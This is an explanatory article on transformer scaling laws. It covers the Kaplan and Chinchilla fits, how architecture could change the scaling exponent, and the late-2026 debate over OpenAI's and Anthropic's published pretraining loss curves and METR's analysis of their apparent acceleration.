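# Scaling limits of transformer models: can better architectures steepen the curve, and how long can scaling continue?

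## What is a scaling curve, and what would make it steeper?

A transformer is the type of neural network used in nearly all large language models, including those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Since 2020 researchers have known that a transformer's errors in predicting text shrink in a regular way as it gets more computation, more text and more parameters. A scaling law is an equation that describes this pattern. To find one, researchers train a family of small and medium-sized models, measure how well each predicts text it has not seen, and fit a curve that they can extend to larger models. Developers use these curves to plan very expensive training runs, which they can often afford only once.

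Each further improvement requires a larger multiple of computation than the last. Whether a better architecture could reduce that multiple is a question about the slope of the curve. The slope is easy to confuse with progress per year and with capability, meaning what a model can do. Progress per year also depends on how fast developers add computation and find efficiencies. Capability rises with better prediction, but not in fixed proportion.

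### What a transformer computes

Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step compares every token with the tokens before it and adds a mix of their information, weighted by relevance, to that token's vector. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write text, it picks a likely token, appends it and repeats the calculation.

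The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside these steps. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) estimate the number of parameters, N, in a standard transformer as about 12 × layers × width², excluding the vocabulary tables (*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*). A model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 therefore has about 1.5 billion parameters.

Training cost follows almost directly from that count. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations to produce a prediction. The model then has to work out how each parameter should change to make the correct token more likely. This backward pass costs about twice as much again, or 4N. Training on D tokens thus takes

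C ≈ 6ND

operations, or FLOP. The 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, with 1.4 trillion training tokens, comes to about 5.9 × 10²³.

The approximation leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, these increase the estimated computation by a fraction equal to the text length in tokens divided by 12 times the model's width. The increase is 5% for 1,024 tokens and a width of 1,600, but it would be more than 80% for 100,000 tokens and a width of 10,000. The approximation therefore works much better for training on short passages than for work on long documents.

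### Loss and perplexity

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model only predicts the next token. Pretraining loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. If the model gave that token a probability of 50%, the loss on it is 0.69. If the model gave it 1%, the loss is 4.6.

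Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing evenly among 7.4 tokens each time. The loss also measures compression, because a better predictor can be used to store a text in fewer bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), treats most of modern AI as a way of using the results of training one very good compressor.

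Loss values depend on the vocabulary and the test text, so a 1.9 from one laboratory and a 2.0 from another may not be comparable. Loss also does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for successful answers or actions, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer at Anthropic, still calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

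### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

The 2020 study covered transformers with from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, trained on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. Loss fell as a power law in parameters, data and compute, provided that the other resources were not the bottleneck. A power law is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes, and its exponent gives the steepness of that line. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5%. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end, but wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually before reaching zero loss".

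"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) recommended spending extra compute mostly on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as many training tokens. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, and all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens.

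That advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They traced much of the disagreement with the 2020 study to the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made during training, which developers normally shrink on a schedule. The 2020 study had used the same schedule length for every run. Loss partway through a long schedule is higher than it would be at the end of a short run with a schedule to match, so training on less data looked less effective than it is. To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues took the same amount of compute as was used for Gopher and trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on over four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

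They also fitted one formula to all their runs:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which remains with unlimited model size and data because even perfect prediction leaves uncertainty about which word a writer will choose. The second term is the penalty for a finite model and the third is the penalty for finite training. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

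These numbers implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas Chinchilla itself had used 20, in line with the other two methods in the same paper. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their values fit the data better and bring the ratio back to about 20. The Chinchilla team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors instead of summing them. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text added further error.

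| | Original fit (2022) | Replication (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size coefficient, A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| Size exponent, α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Data coefficient, B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| Data exponent, β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Compute exponent, γ (derived below) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |

The 20-to-1 ratio has become a rule of thumb, but people often read too much into it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users may train a small model far past that ratio because a small model is cheaper to run.

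### From two resources to one curve

The Chinchilla formula has two inputs, but the argument about scaling mostly concerns one, total compute. To get from two to one, suppose that the developer always splits the budget in the best way. Substitute D = C/(6N) into the formula, differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero. The best split is the one where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

so that a small shift of spending from size to data, or back, no longer helps. Solving for the two quantities gives N proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D proportional to C^(α/(α+β)). Put these back into the formula, and both penalty terms turn out to fall with the same power of compute. They merge into

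L(C) = E + k·C^(−γ), with γ = αβ/(α+β)

where k is a coefficient that absorbs A, B and the other constants. This is the scaling curve, and γ is its scaling exponent.

Equivalently, 1/γ = 1/α + 1/β, so γ is always smaller than both α and β. An architecture that learned far more from each extra token would have a much larger β, but its γ would still be less than α.

If α and β are both one third, γ is one sixth. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that generic features of the transformer hold the exponents at these values. One sixth lies between the two fits in the table, and it makes the arithmetic easy. Reducible loss halves when C^(1/6) doubles, which takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute. If γ were one fifth, it would take 2⁵ = 32 times. This small increase in the exponent halves the compute needed, and the effect compounds with each further halving of the loss. Two halvings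 take 4,096 times the compute at one sixth, and 1,024 times at one fifth.

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 describes how fast total loss falls, because their equation had no floor, so it can't be compared directly with the much larger exponents above. With a floor, the slope of total loss is γ multiplied by the reducible share of the loss. Under the replicated fit, that slope is about 0.07 at a loss of 3 and about 0.05 at a loss of 2.5, with the same γ throughout. A plot of total loss will therefore flatten as models improve, even if the law holds exactly.

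How much the loss can still fall depends heavily on where the floor lies. For Chinchilla's own size and data, the original fit predicts a loss of about 1.92 and the replication predicts 1.97. These totals are close, but the reducible part, which is the loss above the floor, is 0.23 under the original fit and 0.16 under the replication.

### Coefficient, exponent and floor

A new architecture or training method could improve the curve by lowering k, raising γ or lowering E. Researchers compare such improvements with a compute multiplier. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the compute the baseline needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new method needs.

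Take the coefficient first. If the new method has k′ in place of k and everything else stays the same, setting the two losses equal gives

multiplier = (k/k′)^(1/γ)

Compute does not appear on the right-hand side, so the multiplier is the same for a small experiment and for the largest run. On a log-log plot of reducible loss, the line moves down but keeps the same slope. The gain can still be large. With γ at one sixth, lowering the coefficient by 10% reduces this loss as much as using 1.9 times the compute. For example, Chen and colleagues cite results in which Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training), was about 40% more compute-efficient than the standard AdamW across scales.

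Now let the exponent rise from γ to γ′. The same step gives

multiplier = constant × C^(γ′/γ − 1)

where C is the compute that the new method uses. This is a scale-dependent gain. Going from one sixth to one fifth makes the power 0.2, so every tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier by a factor of about 1.6. The table follows both kinds of gain from a common starting point, with the baseline's reducible loss there set to 1.

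| Compute relative to start | Reducible loss, baseline (γ = 1/6) | With coefficient 10% lower | With γ = 1/5 | Multiplier, lower coefficient | Multiplier, larger exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 1.9 | 15.8 |

At first, the method with the better exponent performs worse for the same compute. It overtakes the other after compute increases about 24-fold, so a laboratory that tested both only on small models could easily discard the one that scales better. A method with a good coefficient and a poor exponent can also do well in small experiments and then lose its advantage as compute grows.

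The floor is harder to interpret. If E is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect reader, no architecture can lower it for the same text and context. A model that reads more of the preceding text does face a lower floor, since extra context can only reduce uncertainty. The fitted E might also include some limitation of the architecture that a better one would remove. Suppose a method lowered E by 0.05 and changed nothing else, with γ at one sixth. When the method's reducible loss was 0.5, the multiplier would be 1.9. At 0.16 it would be about 9, and at 0.05 no amount of compute would let the baseline catch up. A multiplier that grows with scale can therefore come from a lower floor as well as from a larger exponent.

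In practice, the three are very difficult to tell apart with only a few dozen training runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard Chinchilla fitting procedure to four published sets of runs, then searched for other values of the constants that fit the data at least as well. When they extended these curves to larger scales, the compute needed for a target loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst. Some of that spread came from poor optimization, which a better algorithm can fix. But on synthetic data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible still disagreed 75-fold at 300 times the training range. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), reports that the choice of equation, training setup and fitting method can each change a study's conclusions.

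Even the replicated Chinchilla exponents have standard errors of 0.02 each. Raising or lowering both by that much changes the compute needed to halve reducible loss, from about 40 times as much to about 62 times. Claims that one architecture has a steeper curve than another are most believable when researchers have trained both over a wide range of compute with well-tuned settings for each, and much weaker when the advantage appears only in extrapolation.

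Whichever of these changes occurs, the pace of progress in years also depends on how quickly training compute grows. On the same curve, the 64-fold increase in compute that halves reducible loss would take three years if compute grew fourfold every year, but six if it only doubled every year.

### Four meanings of "scaling ends"

People who predict the end of scaling can mean different things. In the strictest sense, they mean that loss stops falling as the curve predicts, even when developers add compute in the right proportions. Small departures from the curve are already known. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight curvature in their data and left it for later work. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted run widens. This is a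 weakness in the formula, but it is not yet evidence that larger models stop improving, since a formula can also be wrong by predicting too high a loss.

The law could also hold while the inputs stop growing. Chips, electricity, money and fresh text are all finite, and if one runs short, nobody can move further along the curve. Efficiency gains then become more valuable, because a compute multiplier of 4 is equivalent to having four times the hardware. Unlike a shortage of chips, a shortage of text prevents N and D from growing in balance, as the derivation of γ assumes, and compute spent on model size alone reaches diminishing returns sooner.

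A third possibility is that developers could keep scaling, but the returns would no longer justify the cost. Under the replicated fit, halving Chinchilla's reducible loss would take 49 times the compute and lower total loss from 1.97 to about 1.90. The philosopher Toby Ord has made an argument of this kind, which he calls the "scaling paradox". According to a forum summary, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, he argues that the celebrated scaling laws describe rather bad returns, so progress should stall fairly soon unless AI speeds up research or someone finds a new way to scale. The arithmetic is right, but it measures returns as reductions in loss, while customers pay for capability. We can't determine from the curve alone whether a 4% drop in loss would be worth very little or a great deal.

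Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, draws an analogy with aviation. Airliners had been getting faster for many years before the Boeing 747, so people expected the trend to continue, and Boeing's main project was a supersonic airliner. Concorde showed that supersonic passenger flight was possible, but it never became cheap enough for most passengers, who still fly below the speed of sound today.

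Finally, developers might choose to stop scaling, or at least to wait. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's loss measurements and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. As Kaplan describes the proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports a similar call from OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for agreed limits with safeguards before every step up. A steeper curve would bring laboratories to a limit on loss sooner and with less hardware, but would let them go further under a limit on compute.

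## Has transformer scaling begun to level off?

Within two weeks of each other in late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that AI companies had long kept secret, showing how well each generation of their models predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Prediction loss is still falling at both companies, and OpenAI's fell much faster in 2026 than in the years before, which is hard to reconcile with a plateau. But people who thought they saw one in 2024 and 2025 had reason to, since the loss of OpenAI's released models hardly changed for most of that time.

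### Why many people expected a plateau

The debate took off in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. That month Ilya Sutskever, who had co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His remark carried weight because he had done much to make scaling the industry's strategy.

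OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model so far and expensive to run, and it underwhelmed many users. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, helps explain why. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4.5 a score of 137, compared with 130 for the most recent GPT-4o and 142 for o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released two months earlier. OpenAI had apparently gained more from reinforcement learning on an existing model than from building a bigger one.

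In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever described 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He said the field was now returning to research, but with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything.

Much of this debate conflated two claims. One was that loss no longer fell as the scaling laws predict. The other was that loss fell as predicted, but the resulting models were less useful than people had hoped. Outsiders had no loss figures, so they couldn't tell which was true.

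In late 2026, some experts still thought scaling was approaching its limits. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years, published its third report on 10 November. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the conclusions of the 12 panelists, who include Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. They credit scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but they think new, high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much. They expect future gains to come from better algorithms, smaller models, and letting models reason for longer. They also find no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or company returns.

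This argument is about inputs and returns, and it could be entirely right even if loss keeps following the old curve. The loss figures that OpenAI published twelve days later therefore do not refute it, but they do make it harder to say that scaling has already ended.

### OpenAI's loss series

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 base models, which are models that have been pretrained but have not yet gone through reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested all 13 on the same sample of its own code, which it had held out of training. The values below for the two oldest models are Pachocki's rounded figures. The other values come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on OpenAI's and Anthropic's charts.

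| OpenAI model | Date | Loss on OpenAI's held-out code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

These losses correspond to a perplexity of about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the internal model. Values this low are normal for code, which contains a lot of boilerplate and closing brackets.

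Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 in the two years to o3. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) puts GPT-5.2, from December 2025, close to GPT-4. By this measure, pretraining barely improved in OpenAI's mainstream models for more than two and a half years, and nearly all of their progress came from later stages of training.

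Judged by its loss, GPT-4.5 looks better than it did at its release. Its loss was 0.028 below GPT-4o's, the largest improvement between GPT-4 and the end of 2025, and GPT-5.5 only roughly matched it in 2026. The bigger model did predict text better, but people were disappointed by how little that improvement seemed to be worth. OpenAI has not published how much compute went into GPT-4.5, so we can't tell whether the improvement was as large as the scaling law predicted.

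Some of the flatness may have been a choice. OpenAI serves its models to hundreds of millions of people, which gives it a strong reason to keep them small, so its released models reflect what it could afford to run as well as what it could train. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the chart as support for his view throughout 2025 that pretraining was still improving but had become too boring to attract attention. He is clearly right about 2026, but the support for 2025 comes almost entirely from GPT-4.5.

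### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve, which starts with the first Claude model. These are the main values that 机器之心 gives:

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
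| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | late 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

Anthropic's loss also plateaued, at 0.279 for three Sonnet models in a row. But from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview it fell fairly steadily, by about 0.02 a year.

Whether the loss has fallen faster since then depends heavily on which models are counted. Opus 5.5, from September, has a loss 0.007 below that of Mythos Preview, from five months earlier, which is again a decline of about 0.02 a year. The best internal model, from November, is 0.025 below Mythos Preview, or about 0.04 a year. But companies finish models some time before releasing them, so a line that starts at a released model and ends at an internal one looks steeper than it should. In August, for example, Anthropic's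 newest released model, Fable 5.1, had a loss of 0.248, but the company already had an internal model at 0.238.

The losses reported for Fable 5.2 (0.237) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.761) don't show which model is the better predictor. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, repeats Kaplan's warning that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Units alone can make a large difference. If a token averages four bytes, a loss of 0.90 per token, in the natural logarithms used so far, equals 0.32 bits per byte. The choice of text also matters, because the same model will have a much lower loss on repetitive code than on a novel.

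Even the shapes of loss curves measured on different text are only roughly comparable. Where a model is already close to the irreducible loss, it has little room to improve, so the curve will flatten sooner than on harder text.

### How sharp was the break in 2026?

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the OpenAI series for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint, which fell in February 2026. Loss declined by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and by about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore fell by about 2% a year before the breakpoint and about 14% a year after it.

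The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased model, which is the cautious choice. That model's loss is 0.029 lower than that of GPT-6.2 Astra from the same month, a gap equal to more than two months of decline even at the new pace.

The sevenfold figure is uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report on METR's work, gives a speed-up of four to ten times, depending on how the trend is fitted. The steep line covers only about nine months. The shallow one averages a quick drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with the long flat stretch that followed, so starting the series at GPT-4 would make the break even sharper. The ratio therefore depends as much on how little OpenAI's loss fell before 2026 as on how fast it fell afterwards.

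According to Techkoll, METR added in a December update that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling, while OpenAI's had been relatively flat. METR researchers found no matching change in the trend of broad capability indices such as ECI.

### What could explain the sudden fall?

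Toby Ord, whose argument about poor returns to scaling came up earlier, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but grants it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of held-out data. A small sample is a bigger problem for the level of the loss than for the trend, because every model was tested on the same passages, and an unusually easy or hard passage affects all of them in much the same way.

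Ord also objects to the use of code. Developers train recent models more heavily on code, so loss on code could fall much faster than loss on text in general. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on 19 models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download their parameters. He measured each base model's loss on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mix, using only material that appeared after the models' training data ended. The three losses correlated strongly, so he concludes that the focus on code doesn't matter much.

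The correlation is some evidence against an artefact, but it isn't conclusive. Among models that differ more than a hundredfold in size, the bigger ones tend to be better at everything, so the correlation would be high even if code had improved somewhat faster than the rest. A second company also found a falling curve on its own test text, which is better evidence. A quirk of OpenAI's sample could not cause that, although an industry-wide shift towards code might still exaggerate both curves.

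A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, is another possible cause. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to o200k, which has about twice the vocabulary, for GPT-4o. Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart may not correct for the switch.

If o200k's larger vocabulary covers the same code in fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict and the loss per token goes up. With 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's 0.91 would become about 0.96 in the new units, and GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a real improvement that the chart hides. The switch would then have made the years before 2026 look too flat and the break too sharp. It could not have produced the fall in 2026, because OpenAI had by then been using the new tokenizer for well over a year. A further switch could have produced the drop from 0.904 to 0.761 only by splitting the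 same code into 19% more tokens, when the previous switch went in the opposite direction. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, mention odd tokenizer changes as something auditors might have to judge if loss became a regulated quantity, but that concern is about future figures, when companies would have a motive to make their loss look worse.

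If most of the fall is real, something must have improved pretraining, and AI itself is one candidate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, summarizes its main findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic's capabilities, measured on an internal version of ECI, grew about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. A mix of reasons may have raised the pace at first, but AI automation is probably the main reason it has stayed high.

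Outsiders can't check the second finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment also covers Anthropic rather than OpenAI, and it uses a measure other than loss.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun that year and still active, questions the AI explanation even for Anthropic. On ECI, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single speed-up of about two times, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain the first. So perhaps both came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

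This is a good reason not to read too much into Anthropic's capability scores, but it doesn't help explain the loss curves. Developers measure pretraining loss before that reinforcement learning begins, so a better method of teaching models to reason would not directly lower that loss.

A more ordinary explanation fits OpenAI's timing best. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls it the null hypothesis to beat and faults METR's analysis for omitting it. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, while its researchers kept finding improvements that no large model yet used. Then OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the code name for a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By then OpenAI also had far more compute than its last successful large run had used, so it could scale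 up again quickly. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the largest training runs take three or four months, which leaves enough time for such a run.

A backlog would explain why the break came when it did, why OpenAI's curve was so flat before it, and why the break is much less distinct for Anthropic, which had kept improving in the meantime. AI assistance doesn't easily explain the size of the change. Even if AI had doubled the pace of research at OpenAI, that alone would only roughly double the slope, which rose sevenfold in METR's fit. But AI tools may well have helped OpenAI work through its backlog, so both explanations could be true.

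A company that is catching up should slow down once it has used its stored improvements, whereas a speedup from AI help should persist or grow. Pachocki thinks another rapid series of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027, and expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at its pace since February 2026, compared with almost a year and a half at its earlier pace.

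### Loss over time is not loss against compute

None of this yet answers whether the scaling curve itself has changed. Both companies plotted loss against dates, while a scaling exponent describes how loss changes with compute. The link between them is effective compute, meaning the physical training compute multiplied by all the efficiency gained since some starting date. If effective compute C grows over time, differentiating the scaling curve from the previous section, L = E + k·C^(−γ), gives

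yearly fall in loss = γ × g × (L − E)

where g is the yearly growth in the natural logarithm of C. Fourfold growth, for instance, makes g about 1.39.

If the exponent is fixed and effective compute grows at a steady rate, the reducible loss falls by the same fraction each year, and so by a smaller amount. A chart of loss by date should therefore flatten even when scaling follows the formula exactly. If the chart steepens, the exponent has risen, effective compute has grown faster, or both.

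As an illustration, the table combines METR's two slopes with the exponent of one sixth from the previous section, although that exponent comes from other kinds of text. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists the floor as unknown, so the table includes results for three floors. It uses a loss of 0.91 for the period before the break and 0.82 for the one after.

| Assumed floor, E | Yearly growth in effective compute before February 2026 | Yearly growth after | Exponent needed if growth had not changed |
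|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times | 3 times | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 6 times | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 times | 70 times | 1.7 |

The last column makes it very unlikely that a steeper curve is the whole explanation. An exponent of 1.3 would be more than seven times either fitted value for Chinchilla, and would let a developer halve the reducible loss with only 1.7 times the compute. No one has reported anything like that for language models.

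The very low growth rates before the break support gw's account. If OpenAI had been adding compute and efficiency to its base models at a normal rate, their effective growth would have been faster than 20% to 50% a year. At these rates, OpenAI was barely scaling its released base models, so outsiders could learn very little from its flat curve about what scaling would have achieved.

The exponent could still have changed moderately without the data showing it. With a floor of 0.3, sixfold yearly growth and an exponent of one sixth produce METR's steeper line, and so do 4.5-fold growth and an exponent of one fifth. The difference matters a lot over several more years of scaling, but it doesn't show up on a chart of loss by date. Anthropic's curve has the same ambiguity, although Kaplan credits algorithms rather than larger training runs with most of the recent growth in capabilities, according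 to 机器之心.

Raschka asks for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot would show how much of the fall came from OpenAI using more compute. It would not quite isolate the exponent either, because each new generation also brings new data, a new architecture and better training methods, so a line through the models mixes changes in the coefficient with changes in the slope. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to train small and large models with its 2023 methods and again with its 2026 methods, test them all on the same text, and compare the slopes.

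## What determines the slope of the curve?

An experiment like that would show whether OpenAI's slope had changed, but not why. The reason would depend on what determines the scaling exponent. Some theorists trace it to statistical patterns in the training text, and others to general features of how neural networks store and learn information. On either view, most changes to a transformer should change the coefficient but not the exponent. In a few tasks outside ordinary language modelling, though, researchers have changed the exponent substantially by building the structure of the task into the architecture.

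### Exponents inherited from the data

Predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, from closing a quotation mark to knowing the capital of Mongolia. Eric Michaud and others proposed in 2023 that the usefulness of these skills follows a power law, and that models learn the most useful ones first. For example, suppose the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−1.5). After a model has learned the first n skills, the remaining reducible loss is the total frequency of the others, which is proportional to n^(−0.5). Learning four times as many skills therefore halves the reducible loss. If every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the amount of text D needed to reach the n-th skill grows as n^1.5, so learning four times as many skills takes eight times as much text. The reducible loss therefore falls as D^(−1/3).

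An architecture that needed half as many examples for every skill would reach the same loss with half the text at any scale, so the coefficient would improve but the exponent would stay the same. To raise the exponent, it would have to save a larger fraction of the examples on rare skills than on common ones. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) gives the exponent as ρ(b − 1), where the importance of the k-th component of a task falls as k^(−b) and the number of components learned grows as the resources spent to the power ρ. In the example, b is 1.5 and ρ is two thirds. The task sets b, but ρ also depends on the architecture and training method. The formula assumes that models learn components roughly in order of importance, and a model that skips some hard components and learns many later ones can do better.

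Nobody has a list of the skills in language and their frequencies, so this theory is hard to test directly. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, replace the skills with two properties of text that researchers can measure. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which is roughly as n^(−q). In a dataset of D tokens, the random noise in a measured correlation is about D^(−1/2), and a model can't use a correlation that it can't distinguish from noise. Setting the two equal gives the longest distance that the model can use:

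n* ∝ D^(1/(2q))

The other property is how much a longer context helps. With more preceding tokens to go on, uncertainty about the next one falls towards its floor as n^(−p). A model with a usable context of n* tokens therefore has

reducible loss ∝ D^(−p/(2q))

| Dataset | p | q | Predicted data exponent | Data needed to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 | about 40 times |
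| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 | about 140 times |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained small transformers on subsets of TinyStories, a collection of short stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The slopes matched the predictions within error, without anything being adjusted to fit the learning curves. For a stricter test, they separated the loss by context length. The separate curves started to fall at very different amounts of data, but they nearly coincided after rescaling by the predicted powers of n. This is hard to explain unless growth in usable context drives the fall in loss.

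In these experiments the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, while frontier models train on trillions of tokens and have context windows of more than 100,000. The theory also assumes that a model quickly learns to use everything in its usable context. Shallow networks probably can't, so they should have worse exponents. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures can, perhaps including non-transformers such as Mamba. If so, these architectures would all have the same exponent on the same text and differ only in their coefficients.

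### Exponents built into the model

Scaling laws may not require power laws in the data. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, generated sequences by walking at random around a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links. Neither the network nor the walks contained power laws, but two-layer transformers trained to predict the next point still improved as a power law in both model size and amount of data.

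Liu and Gore, whose exponents of one third gave the one-sixth law used so far, explain such results by generic mechanisms. They split the loss into a floor and three penalties:

L = E + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

Here m is the model's width, ℓ is its number of layers and τ is training time, measured in steps weighted by the learning rate. With well-chosen settings, τ grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens. On this interpretation, pretraining is therefore limited by the number of steps rather than the amount of text.

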